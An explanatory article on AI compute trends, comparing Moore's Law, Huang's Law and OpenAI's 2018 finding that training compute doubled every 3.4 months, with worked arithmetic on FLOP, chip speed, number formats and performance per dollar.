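# OpenAI's Law, Moore's Law and Huang's Law: compute use and hardware improvement as drivers of AI progress

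## What compute is, and how its growth divides between supply and demand

Moore's Law, Huang's Law and OpenAI's Law are informal names for three computing trends that affect progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that carry out calculations) on a chip doubles about every two years. Huang's Law is the claim that graphics chips improve at AI work much faster than that, with performance more than doubling each year, according to an article quoted in The Chip Letter, a chip industry newsletter. OpenAI's Law, the loosest of the three names, refers to the rapid growth in the amount of calculation used to train the largest AI models, which the AI company OpenAI found in 2018 to be doubling every 3.4 months.

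Moore's Law describes growth in transistors per chip, Huang's Law in performance per graphics chip, and OpenAI's Law in operations per training run. The first two describe what engineers can make, so they can be classed as laws about supply. OpenAI's Law is roughly half about demand, because the number of operations depends partly on how many chips somebody decides to buy and how long they run them.

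### Operations, chips and training runs

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run an AI system, though people also use the word for the hardware itself. Its unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, which matches how chip makers usually report speed. The total compute for a training run is given in FLOP, while a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

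OpenAI reported its 2018 results in a third unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* rounds to 10^20. In Epoch AI's list, the image-recognition network AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train in 2012, the language model GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 in 2020, and xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 in 2025, about a billion times as much as AlexNet.

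Nearly all of these models are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. The computer combines the parameters with the input by multiplying and adding, layer after layer. Training determines the parameters' values. For each piece of training data, the computer runs the network forwards to get an output (the forward pass), then works backwards through it to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). Inference means running the finished model to produce answers, and it needs only the forward pass. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the usual rule of thumb for language models. The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token (a word or a fragment of one), and the backward pass takes about 4, so training takes about 6.

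A chatbot uses far less compute to give one answer than was used to train it, but a popular model gives a great many answers. In 2018, OpenAI believed that inference, the running of trained models, still used most of the world's neural network compute. Its analysis *AI and Compute* nonetheless tracked the compute used to train a single model, because OpenAI thought this number was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Training compute in this sense covers the final version of a model and excludes earlier experiments and abandoned attempts.

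The work runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip makers first designed for drawing images. GPUs suit neural networks because they do thousands of simple operations at once. Google's TPUs are custom chips for neural networks. A large model needs far more operations than one chip can do in a reasonable time, so developers wire many chips into a cluster that works on one model. Erben and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and that in July 2024 xAI's Memphis site became the first to reach 100,000 H100s.

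### The compute identity

Four numbers fix the compute of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Speed here is the peak speed on the chip's data sheet, and utilisation is the share of that peak which the real workload achieves. The formula is true by definition, so data cannot refute it, but the values entered into it can be inaccurate.

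A hypothetical training run uses 10,000 chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run would use about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 400,000 petaflop/s-days. A single chip would need some 2,700 years to do the same work. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens would take a similar amount of compute, about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, under the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 405B, a real model of about this size, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

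When developers disclose enough information, compute estimates based on hardware and those based on counting operations usually agree within a factor of two, according to Erben and colleagues. But many developers disclose very little. Epoch AI labels some entries in its database as speculative, including GPT-4, which means the true value has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 31 of the estimate. An error that large would make a comparison between two models unreliable, but it matters less for a trend spanning nine orders of magnitude, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

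Speed per chip is the term that reflects hardware improvement, and Huang's Law describes its growth. Moore's Law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which is one of the ways to make a chip faster. Speed per chip also depends partly on developers' choices. A chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who learns to train at lower precision gets more speed from the same chip.

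The number of chips and the training time are mainly up to the developer. But a developer can use only as many chips as manufacturers can supply and its software can keep busy on one model. OpenAI attributed the growth primarily to researchers "repeatedly finding ways to use more chips in parallel" and to their willingness to pay. Training time has a softer limit. Erben and colleagues put most state-of-the-art runs at two to four months, and Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, which would leave room for only a few more doublings of training time.

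Utilisation does not fit neatly under either supply or demand. Chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish, so language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of peak performance. Better networking and better software can both raise this figure. But utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a run already at 40% can improve by at most 2.5x. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, utilisation rose only about 1.1x a year, and the group left it out of its account of what drives compute growth.

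OpenAI's Law describes the left-hand side of the identity, which is the product of all four terms. Its doubling time of 3.4 months is not directly comparable to the two years of Moore's Law, which describes transistor counts, a contributor to one of those terms. If developers add any chips while chips get faster, the product will grow faster than chip performance.

### Compute as money

The same quantity has a second form:

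training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

The price of running one chip for an hour connects the two identities. Spending is the number of chips times the hours times that price. FLOP per dollar is the number of operations a chip actually completes in an hour, divided by that price. Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar cancels the price and leaves the four terms of the first identity. If the 10,000 chips in the example rent for $2 an hour each, the run costs $48 million and each dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP.

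The amount spent on a training run depends on how "spending" is defined. A company that owns its cluster may count the full purchase price of the chips, or only a share of it based on how much of their working life the run uses, and the two figures can differ widely. OpenAI noted in 2018 that the largest runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, but that the cost spread over the hardware's life was much lower. FLOP per dollar also differs from price-performance, the usual measure of value in chips, which is a chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its price. Price-performance ignores utilisation and how long the chip stays in service.

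### Doubling times and shares of growth

Writers on compute express growth as either a doubling time or a yearly factor. If a quantity doubles every T months, it doubles 12/T times a year and so grows by a factor of 2^(12/T). Conversely, T is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor, so fourfold growth a year means a doubling every six months.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
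|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4x | 5.7x |
| 18 months | 1.6x | 10x |
| 12 months | 2x | 32x |
| 6 months | 4x | about 1,000x |
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | about 205,000x |

When a doubling time is short, a small change in it greatly changes the growth it implies over several years. The research project AI Impacts quoted OpenAI's figure as 3.5 months, before OpenAI corrected it to 3.4. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.5 months gives growth of about 145,000x, almost 30% less than 3.4 months does. Changing a two-year doubling time by the same tenth of a month would hardly affect the growth over that period.

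The factors that make up compute multiply, so growth can be divided between them by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In practice this means counting doublings. Suppose the developer in the example does a second run on 40,000 chips that are each twice as fast, with time and utilisation unchanged. Compute rises eightfold, which is three doublings. One comes from faster chips and two from extra chips, so speed accounts for a third of the growth and the number of chips for two thirds. Percentage increases cannot be divided this way, because faster chips alone would have added 100% and extra chips alone 300%, but the total rose by 700%, which leaves 300 percentage points that belong to neither.

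Epoch AI applied this method to real training runs. It fitted separate trends since 2018 to chip speed, number of chips and training time, which multiply to growth of about 3.6x a year, while training compute grew by about 4.2x a year. Developers don't report all three figures for every model, so each trend is based on a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, the product grew by about 4.3x a year, and the discrepancy largely disappeared.

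A split of this kind also depends on which identity one starts from, because "better hardware" can mean faster chips or cheaper computation. Suppose the faster chips in the second run rent for $4 an hour, twice the old price. Spending then rises eightfold and FLOP per dollar stays the same, so the identity based on money attributes the whole increase to spending. The identity based on chip count and speed attributes a third of it to faster chips. If the new chips had rented for the old price of $2, both identities would have attributed a third to hardware.

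### Demand is not the same as consumption

OpenStax's *3.1 Demand, Supply, and Equilibrium in Markets for Goods and Services*, a chapter of an open textbook, defines demand as the amount of a good that buyers are willing and able to purchase at each price. Demand in this sense is a whole schedule of prices and amounts, drawn on a graph as a curve, so neither spending nor the number of chips is the same thing as demand. Supply is the matching schedule for sellers. The quantity consumed is a single point, which in an ordinary market lies where the two curves cross.

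Consumption can therefore grow while demand stays exactly where it was. If chip makers find a cheaper way to produce compute, the price falls and developers buy more, because they move along a curve that was there all along. A textbook from Macmillan calls this an increase in the quantity demanded and reserves "an increase in demand" for a shift of the whole curve. For compute, such a shift would mean that developers want more at every price, perhaps because an experiment has persuaded them that larger models are worth building, or because investors have handed them more money. (Ability to pay counts as part of demand.)

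Prices help to tell these cases apart when only one curve moves, because more supply lowers the price and more demand raises it. In AI both curves have been moving for years, so even a full record of prices and spending may not show how much each contributed. Suppose the price of compute halves and consumption rises fourfold, so that spending doubles. Perhaps demand never shifted, and developers would always have bought four times as much at half the price. Or perhaps they would have bought only twice as much at half the price, for the same total spending, and the other doubling came from new demand for large models. Compute, price and spending are the same either way, so the doubled spending does not prove that demand rose.

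Early economists faced the same difficulty when they tried to estimate demand and supply for goods from herring to butter, as Angrist and Krueger recount in *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification*. When both curves shift over time, each observed price and quantity is a point on both, so a line through those points need not match either curve. The solution is to find something that shifts only one curve. For compute, an accident at a chip factory might shift supply without shifting demand.

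Consumption is an even poorer measure of demand during a shortage. In OpenStax's example of a gasoline market, drivers want 700 million gallons at $1.20 a gallon, but sellers offer only 550 million. Sales at that price are therefore 550 million gallons, which leaves out the other 150 million that drivers wanted. Compute use similarly leaves out the unmet demand of developers on waiting lists for GPUs.

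A company's training compute can also jump without it buying more chips, because training is only one use of the chips it already has. OpenAI pointed out in 2018 that companies had much larger fleets of chips for inference, which they could repurpose for training.

OpenAI's Law measures compute consumption, so calling it a "demand-side law" confuses consumption with demand. The label rightly reflects that the growth went well beyond what faster chips alone could supply, and that developers had to decide to pay for it. But in a later addendum, which extended the data back to 1959, OpenAI attributed the pattern to a combination of limits on the compute researchers could use and their willingness to spend, and added that the data alone did not support a strong conclusion. Even a long, carefully measured series of training runs can't separate supply from demand, because the curve would look the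 same whether developers wanted more compute or sellers offered it more cheaply.

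## Moore's Law and Huang's Law, 1965 to 2026: what the hardware trends measure

Moore's Law began as a claim about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965), then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, reasoned that putting more components (such as transistors, resistors and diodes) on a chip at first makes each one cheaper, because the same silicon and packaging carry more of them. Beyond a certain point, a larger circuit is so likely to contain a defect that the cost per component rises again. The number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component therefore depends on the year, and in 1965 it was about 50.

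Moore estimated that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. His figures were also rough. He predicted about 1,000 components for 1970, 20 times the 1965 number, but five annual doublings would have given 32 times.

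According to the Computer History Museum, Moore cut the rate in 1975 to one doubling every two years, which people now call Moore's Law. Over ten years, annual doubling multiplies a count by 1,024, while the revised rate multiplies it by 32.

The slower rate has held up well. Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU, has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, called dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The increase from 50 components in 1965 to 168 billion on one die in 2026 is between 31 and 32 doublings, or one about every 23 months. The comparison is loose, because Moore counted components on the cheapest kind of chip to make, and each Rubin die is about as large as a die can be.

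### Why smaller transistors ran faster, and when that stopped

Shrinking transistors also made them faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. Merritt explains in *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that Moore pointed this out in 1965 and that the IBM scientist Robert Dennard and his co-authors turned it into a formula in 1974. Engineers call the effect Dennard scaling.

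Suppose a chip maker divides every dimension of a transistor by k, and divides its voltage by k as well. Each transistor then takes up 1/k² of the area, so k² times as many fit on the chip. Each also switches k times as fast, because it has less charge to move. The power a switching transistor uses depends on three quantities:

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

Capacitance (the charge needed to change the voltage by a given amount) falls by a factor of k, the square of the voltage falls by k², and the frequency rises by k. Power per transistor therefore falls by k². Since the chip has k² times as many transistors, it gives off the same heat as before. If k is 1.4, the chip has twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, so it can do about 2.8 times the work without getting hotter. As long as a wafer of silicon cost about the same to process, each transistor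 cost half as much.

This stopped working in the mid-2000s. The Chip Letter dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2006, and Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* puts the plateau in clock speeds at 2004. Transistors that run on a very low voltage leak current even when they are off, so chip makers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size. If the voltage in the formula stays fixed, so does the power per transistor. A chip with twice as many transistors then gives off twice the heat, so engineers had to stop raising clock speeds.

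In an October 2025 speech, *NVIDIA at GTC October*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, distinguished transistor counts, which kept rising, from transistor performance. Extra transistors that run no faster help only with work that a chip can split up and do at the same time. Many ordinary programs run one step after another, and The Chip Letter shows that their speed has lagged behind the growth in transistor counts for more than a decade. A neural network's calculations split up easily, so GPU designers can use extra transistors to add arithmetic units.

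The cost of a transistor, by contrast, fell until 2011 and has risen since, according to figures from International Business Strategies cited in Asterisk. By 2023, a transistor made with the most advanced process cost about as much as one did in 2005. Moore originally defined his law in terms of cost, and by that standard it failed more than a decade ago.

Moore's Law continues by transistor count, though recently more slowly. AI Scroll's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* gives 208 billion transistors for Blackwell, the GPU generation before Rubin, so Rubin has 1.6 times as many. Both GPUs consist of two dies, each about as large as chip-making machines can print (the source for Rubin is WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*), so nearly all of the increase must come from packing transistors more densely. Since the two generations are roughly two years apart, density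 has been doubling every two and a half to three years.

### A forecast that became a plan

Companies in the chip industry deliberately kept to Moore's rate. To bring out a new generation of chips, a chip maker needs new machines and materials from other companies, and these must be ready at about the same time. Moore's well-known rate gave all these companies a common target. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes Moore's prediction as a goal that guided the industry for fifty years, and The Chip Letter calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. The industry also planned formally through the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. Its chair, Paolo Gargini, expected the printing of circuits with light to reach its limits around 2029, according to Asterisk.

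The supply of better chips also depended on chip makers expecting steady demand, without which they would have had much less reason to keep investing. The Computer History Museum reports that Moore first made his prediction to interest customers in Fairchild's more complex chips. Later, Intel and its competitors could develop a denser chip every two years knowing that buyers would be waiting for it.

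Chip makers also had to spend more and more on each doubling to keep Moore's Law going. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth rate of transistor density with the number of researchers that the industry's research spending could pay for. Density kept growing at a roughly constant rate while research effort rose steeply, so progress per researcher fell. Chip makers could have chosen to spend less and accept slower growth in density.

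### Three rates for Huang's Law

At a company conference in 2018, Huang said that Nvidia's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, compared with a tenfold gain under Moore's Law, and announced "a supercharged law". His example was a simulation of how molecules move, which is not an AI workload. A 25x gain in five years is about 1.9x a year, or a doubling every 13 months. His tenfold figure for Moore's Law implies a doubling every 18 months, which matches a popular version of the law about performance. Moore's own rate, a doubling of transistor counts every two years, gives 5.7x in five years.

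The name came from Tekla Perry, a journalist at the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Perry (2018) reported in *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* that Huang wanted to count advances in architecture, memory, interconnects (the links between chips) and algorithms as well as circuits on a chip. Two years later, Christopher Mims of the *Wall Street Journal* made the name widely known and applied it to AI.

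In an article quoted by The Chip Letter, Mims defines Huang's Law as performance more than doubling every two years. The article then reports that the speed of Nvidia's chips on an important class of AI calculations rose 317-fold between November 2012 and May 2020, which is a doubling every 11 months. Over a decade, doubling every two years gives a 32x increase, while doubling every 11 months gives almost 2,000x. Most later accounts use a rate close to one doubling a year.

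The figure of 317 came from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, and it matches a chart that he has kept up to date since. The chart in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), his slides for the chip engineers' conference Hot Chips, starts with the K20X, a 2012 GPU that performs 3.94 trillion operations a second. The A100, from 2020, performs 1,248 trillion, 317 times as many. Dally's version of Huang's Law compares each chip's speed in the fastest number format it offers for AI, so the K20X figure counts operations on 32-bit numbers and the A100 figure counts operations on 8-bit numbers.

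### Dally's thousandfold gain

As of 2023, the chart ended with the H100, which ran 4,000 trillion operations a second, about 1,000 times as many as the K20X roughly ten years earlier. Dally attributed the gain to four causes, which contributed factors of 16, 12.5, 2.5 and 2, for a product of 1,000. Counting the doublings each cause contributed gives its share of the gain.

| Cause | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
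|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16x | 4.0 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 3.6 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 1.3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2x | 1.0 | 10% |
| All four | 1,000x | 10.0 | 100% |

Number formats made the largest difference. Nvidia had designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, which need 32-bit precision, but neural networks tolerate much more rounding. Long multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length, and numbers a quarter as long need about a sixteenth as much. In the energy measurements in Dally's slides, a 32-bit whole-number multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit one takes 0.2, about a fifteenth as much. Saving energy matters because heat limits how many operations a chip can do each second.

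Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for each instruction fetched. Before calculating, a GPU has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers involved. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture at the National University of Singapore, put the energy for these steps at about 30 picojoules. An instruction to do one multiplication and one addition uses only 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic, so the overhead is 20 times as large. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two small matrices (grids of numbers), which does 128 operations for 110 picojoules, excluding overhead. With overhead included, the energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, a fourteenfold saving that is close to Dally's factor of 12.5. Nvidia calls the circuits that carry out these instructions "tensor cores".

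Of the four causes, the manufacturing process is the one that corresponds to Moore's Law. It went from the 28 nm generation to the 5 nm generation, and these names suggest a much larger improvement than the 2.5x Dally attributes to it. In the 2026 lecture, he said the numbers in the names were "a little bit made up". He said the spacing of the metal wires on a chip shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between the 28 nm and 4 nm processes, while the names imply a factor of seven.

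Many of a neural network's parameters hardly affect its output. To use sparsity, a developer sets two of every four parameters to zero, and the chip skips the multiplications by zero. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, which doubles the stated speed. For developers who do not prune their networks this way, the H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a gain of about 500x since 2012.

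The Next Platform, a trade publication, divided the same 1,000x gain differently. It credited shorter numbers with only 4x, because 8 bits is a quarter of 32, and architecture with 100x. This division lowers the share of doublings due to number formats from 40% to 20%. The energy measurements seem to favor Dally's larger factor for multiplication, but the energy needed to move numbers around a chip is proportional to their length, so the true figure for a whole workload probably lies between the two.

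Both divisions attribute 2.5x to manufacturing. Joel Hruska, a technology journalist, argued in 2020 that Huang's Law is an illusion because it cannot exist without Moore's Law. The Chip Letter answers that there would have been dramatic improvements even without Moore's Law, and Dally's factors support this. But those factors may understate the role of manufacturing. In the 2026 lecture, Dally measured manufacturing's contribution by performance per watt, which leaves out the room that smaller transistors make for extra arithmetic units and matrix circuits.

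### How many bits are left

Hruska also warned that chip makers had been making the easiest improvements first. By 2026 Dally's chart extended to Blackwell and showed a total gain of 5,000x in 12 years, still about one doubling a year. Manufacturing now accounted for 3x, number formats for 32x, sparsity for 2x and the second die for another 2x, which leaves about 13x for complex instructions.

A comparison of the chart's two versions shows that most of the latest fivefold gain, from the H100 to Blackwell, came from smaller number formats and a second die. Nvidia moved from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, which doubled the factor for number formats from 16 to 32. The second die doubled the speed again. "We kind of cheated a little bit," Dally said of counting two dies as one GPU. Manufacturing and better instructions together supplied only the remaining 1.25x. Buyers could already get the benefit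 of a second die by buying two chips, though the fast link between Blackwell's dies makes them easier to use as one.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and Nvidia's researchers had to work to make that enough. In NVFP4, the company's 4-bit format, every group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which stretches or shrinks the available values to fit the group. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits. The software can also clip rare extreme values, which makes those values less accurate but allows finer steps where most of the numbers lie. Dally said that with the best choice of range, 4 bits are almost as accurate as 6.

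Shorter numbers have already provided a 32x speedup, but they cannot provide another. Only two halvings remain, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, and they would add 4x in total if each doubled the speed, as the step from 8 to 4 bits did. NUS School of Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) reports that Dally still sees room for improvement beyond today's 4-bit systems. One of his ideas, which may well work, is to store the logarithm of each number. Multiplication would then require no more computation than addition, and the worst rounding error in a 4-bit format would fall from 13% to 9%.

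Measuring chips at a fixed precision removes the effect of number formats from the comparison. Epoch AI finds that the speed of AI chips on 16-bit numbers has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, which is slower than Moore's Law. The series leaves out the extra speed of tensor cores, so it excludes the effects of both complex instructions and shorter numbers.

The speed of Rubin, the chip Nvidia unveiled in January 2026, depends heavily on the number format. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports 50 petaflops for inference in NVFP4, compared with 10 for Blackwell. A petaflop here is 10^15 operations a second. Nvidia gives speeds in several formats for an installation of 40,000 Rubin GPUs, and dividing these by 40,000 gives the speed per GPU.

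| Number format | H100, petaflops | Rubin, petaflops | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | 4 | 4x |
| 8-bit | 2 | 17.5 | 8.8x |
| 4-bit, training | not supported | 35 | – |
| 4-bit, inference | not supported | 50 | – |

The H100 figures leave out sparsity, and Rubin's probably do too, except for the last. Over roughly four years, speed on 16-bit numbers rose fourfold, but it only doubled per die, because Rubin has two dies instead of one. Nvidia's engineers chose to devote more of the chip to shorter number formats, and a developer who can train in 8 bits does get the larger gain. A 16-bit comparison therefore understates Rubin's value to that developer, while the headline figures overstate it for anyone who needs more precision.

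The fivefold gain over Blackwell is also uncertain. The engineer Glenn Lockwood assumes that Rubin's 50 petaflops include sparsity. Blackwell's 10 petaflops do not appear to, because Dally's 5,000-fold gain implies about 20 petaflops with sparsity. If Lockwood is right, the like-for-like gain in inference is 2.5x. Rubin's training figure of 35 petaflops, 3.5 times Blackwell's, is probably the fairer comparison.

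### Peak speed and the speed of memory

The speeds given so far are peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if its arithmetic units never wait for data. Asterisk reports that over 20 years peak arithmetic speed rose 90,000-fold, while the rate at which chips can read data from memory rose only 30-fold.

Nvidia has lately done better than that. The H100 in Dally's slides reads 3.4 terabytes a second and Rubin reads 22, about 6.5 times as many, while peak speed rose 12.5 times, from the H100's 4 petaflops with sparsity to Rubin's 50. Rubin therefore has to do nearly twice as many operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. But its peak speed is for 4-bit numbers, and the H100's is for 8-bit numbers. A byte holds two 4-bit numbers, so both chips need somewhat over 1,100 operations per number. Memory kept pace with arithmetic only because the numbers got shorter, and that will stop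 helping once they can't get any shorter.

Chatbots often perform far fewer than 1,100 operations per number. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, Dally explained in the 2026 lecture, the GPU must read every parameter from memory for each new token and uses each parameter in only one multiplication. The arithmetic units are therefore idle nearly all the time. Operators reduce this idle time by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them, but each user then waits longer. Faster arithmetic does speed up the processing of a long prompt, because the chip can work on all the prompt's tokens together.

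MLPerf, a non-profit organisation, gives some idea of achieved speed by timing how long different machines take to complete the same AI training tasks. Dally's 2023 slides show the H100 running up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first entry two and a half years earlier, although the H100's peak speed was only 3.2 times as high. The 6.7x gain, which appears to exceed Huang's Law, was the best result of eight tests, and better software alone had by then made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast as in its first entry. Six months of software work later sped up the H100 by another 2.5x to 3x, according to the 2026 lecture. A new chip's first results understate what it can do, so comparing a well-tuned chip with a new one mixes hardware progress with software progress.

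### What a dollar buys

GPUs have become more expensive as they have become faster. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell GPU that went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation. It delivers about 200 times the performance, so each dollar buys roughly 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, performance grew about 1.8x a year, prices 1.2x a year and performance per dollar 1.5x a year. The rise in prices offset about a third of the doublings in performance.

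A broader set of data gives the same estimate of about 1.5x a year. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold, across 24 kinds of chip, by the amount buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. *Trends in AI* (2026), Epoch AI's summary of its main figures, uses the same rate.

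This measure multiplies each chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones therefore gets the same score in both formats, so the measure excludes most of the gain from shorter numbers. Performance per dollar grew unevenly, rising only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as buyers switched from the H100 to Blackwell. The data cover three years and only one such switch, so they are limited evidence of a trend.

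An earlier Epoch AI study used a longer data series and found a slower rate of improvement. Across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. For the GPUs that AI researchers typically used, it doubled every 2.1 years. The table compares these rates with the others.

| What the trend measures | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
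| Speed per Nvidia GPU, in its fastest format | 12 years to Blackwell | 2.0x | 12 months | Dally's 2026 lecture |
| Performance per dollar, adjusted for number length | 2023–2025 | 1.5x | 20 months | Epoch AI |
| Transistors per die, from Moore's 50 to Rubin | 1965–2026 | 1.4x | 23 months | own calculation |
| Speed on 16-bit numbers, without tensor cores | 2008–2025 | 1.4x | 28 months | Epoch AI |
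| FLOP/s per dollar, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 1.3x | 30 months | Epoch AI |

Huang's Law is accurate only for the first row. Growth of 2.0x a year compounds to about 1,000x over ten years, but performance per dollar grows 1.5x a year, so a developer with a fixed budget gets about 55x over the same period.

Prices also reflect what buyers will pay, so performance per dollar depends on more than engineering. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought two and a half times as much performance as one spent on Nvidia's GB300. Part of the difference is that Google designs the TPU and pays only what it costs to have it made, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin.

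If demand is strong enough, a seller can keep much of the benefit of a better chip by raising its price. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, expects Rubin GPUs to cost far more than Blackwell ones and speculates, without knowing the prices, that Nvidia's habit of pricing by value might make them close to five times as expensive per watt. A price rise of that size would offset most or all of Rubin's gain in speed, so performance per dollar would hardly improve.

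### Nvidia's case for measuring whole systems

Nvidia argues that a single chip is the wrong thing to measure. Large language models do not fit on one GPU, so even answering a question can take tens of GPUs, and their combined speed depends on how fast they exchange results. Dally said in 2026 that the compute needed to train a leading model had grown about ten million-fold since 2012. GPUs had become only 5,000 times as fast, so developers had to make up the remaining factor of 2,000 by running many of them in parallel. According to Merritt, Dally told the Hot Chips audience in 2023 that the growth of language models was "setting the pace" for hardware makers. On this account, chips became faster partly in response to demand.

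Nvidia designs its GPUs, the processors that direct them, the network, the software and the cooling together. It calls this "extreme co-design" and treats the whole data centre as the unit of compute. Its network switches, for example, add up results from different GPUs as the data passes through, which halves the traffic. The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a single rack that connects 72 Rubin GPUs so fast that software can treat them as one. Huang, quoted by the 311 Institute, argues that a company that builds every layer at once can progress faster than Moore's Law because it can improve all of them.

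This is a sound reason to measure systems, but a system's total speed also grows when its maker adds chips. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reports Nvidia's claim that its systems provide 40 million times as much compute as ten years ago. A Rubin GPU is only about 2,400 times as fast as the P100 of 2016, even when each runs in its fastest number format. That leaves a factor of about 17,000, much of which presumably comes from putting more GPUs into each system. Customers pay for those GPUs, so that part of the gain should be counted as spending rather than hardware improvement.

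The 311 Institute also reports Huang's claim that one new system ran inference on AI models more than 30 times as fast as the previous generation. No GPU in Dally's chart is more than about six times as fast as its predecessor, so most of the speedup must come from the connections between chips, from software or from the choice of a workload that suits the new system.

Dividing a system's performance by its number of GPUs, its price or its power consumption corrects for differences in size. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia claims that the Rubin rack can train one common type of language model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell needs. Each Rubin GPU would then do four times as much work as a Blackwell GPU, with a peak training speed 3.5 times as high. If the claim is accurate, faster memory, better connections and the other benefits of co-design add about 14% to the performance expected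 from the chip's peak speed alone.

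## OpenAI's 2018 measurement of training compute, and how it came to be called a law

The doubling time of 3.4 months comes from *AI and Compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote for OpenAI in May 2018. They attributed progress in AI to better algorithms, more data and more compute. Algorithms and data are hard to track over time, but anyone who knows enough about a training run can count its operations. They believed that in many areas more compute predictably led to better results, although they granted that a huge run sometimes only exposes an algorithm's flaws.

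OpenAI could instead have tracked the speed of a single GPU or the capacity of the largest data centre. The speed of one GPU leaves out the number of chips in a training run, which was growing fast. A data centre's capacity includes chips that work on unrelated jobs. Developers could not simply use them all to train one model, because limits on parallelism (splitting a job between chips that work at the same time) restricted how large a model could be and how much training it could usefully get. A company could therefore double its data centre without being able to train a bigger model.

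### Which models counted

Amodei and Hernandez included a result only if it was fairly prominent, if its training had been compute-heavy by the standards of its day, and if its published details allowed an estimate. Their trend therefore describes the most compute-intensive published work rather than AI research in general.

A chart of the most influential papers would have run far below OpenAI's chart. OpenAI separately listed six notable results that had needed little compute. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training the transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than OpenAI's estimate of 0.117 for ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2015. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that the AI company DeepMind announced a few months after the transformer, took about 1,700 petaflop/s-days,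 if it used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is nearly 20,000 times as much as the transformer.

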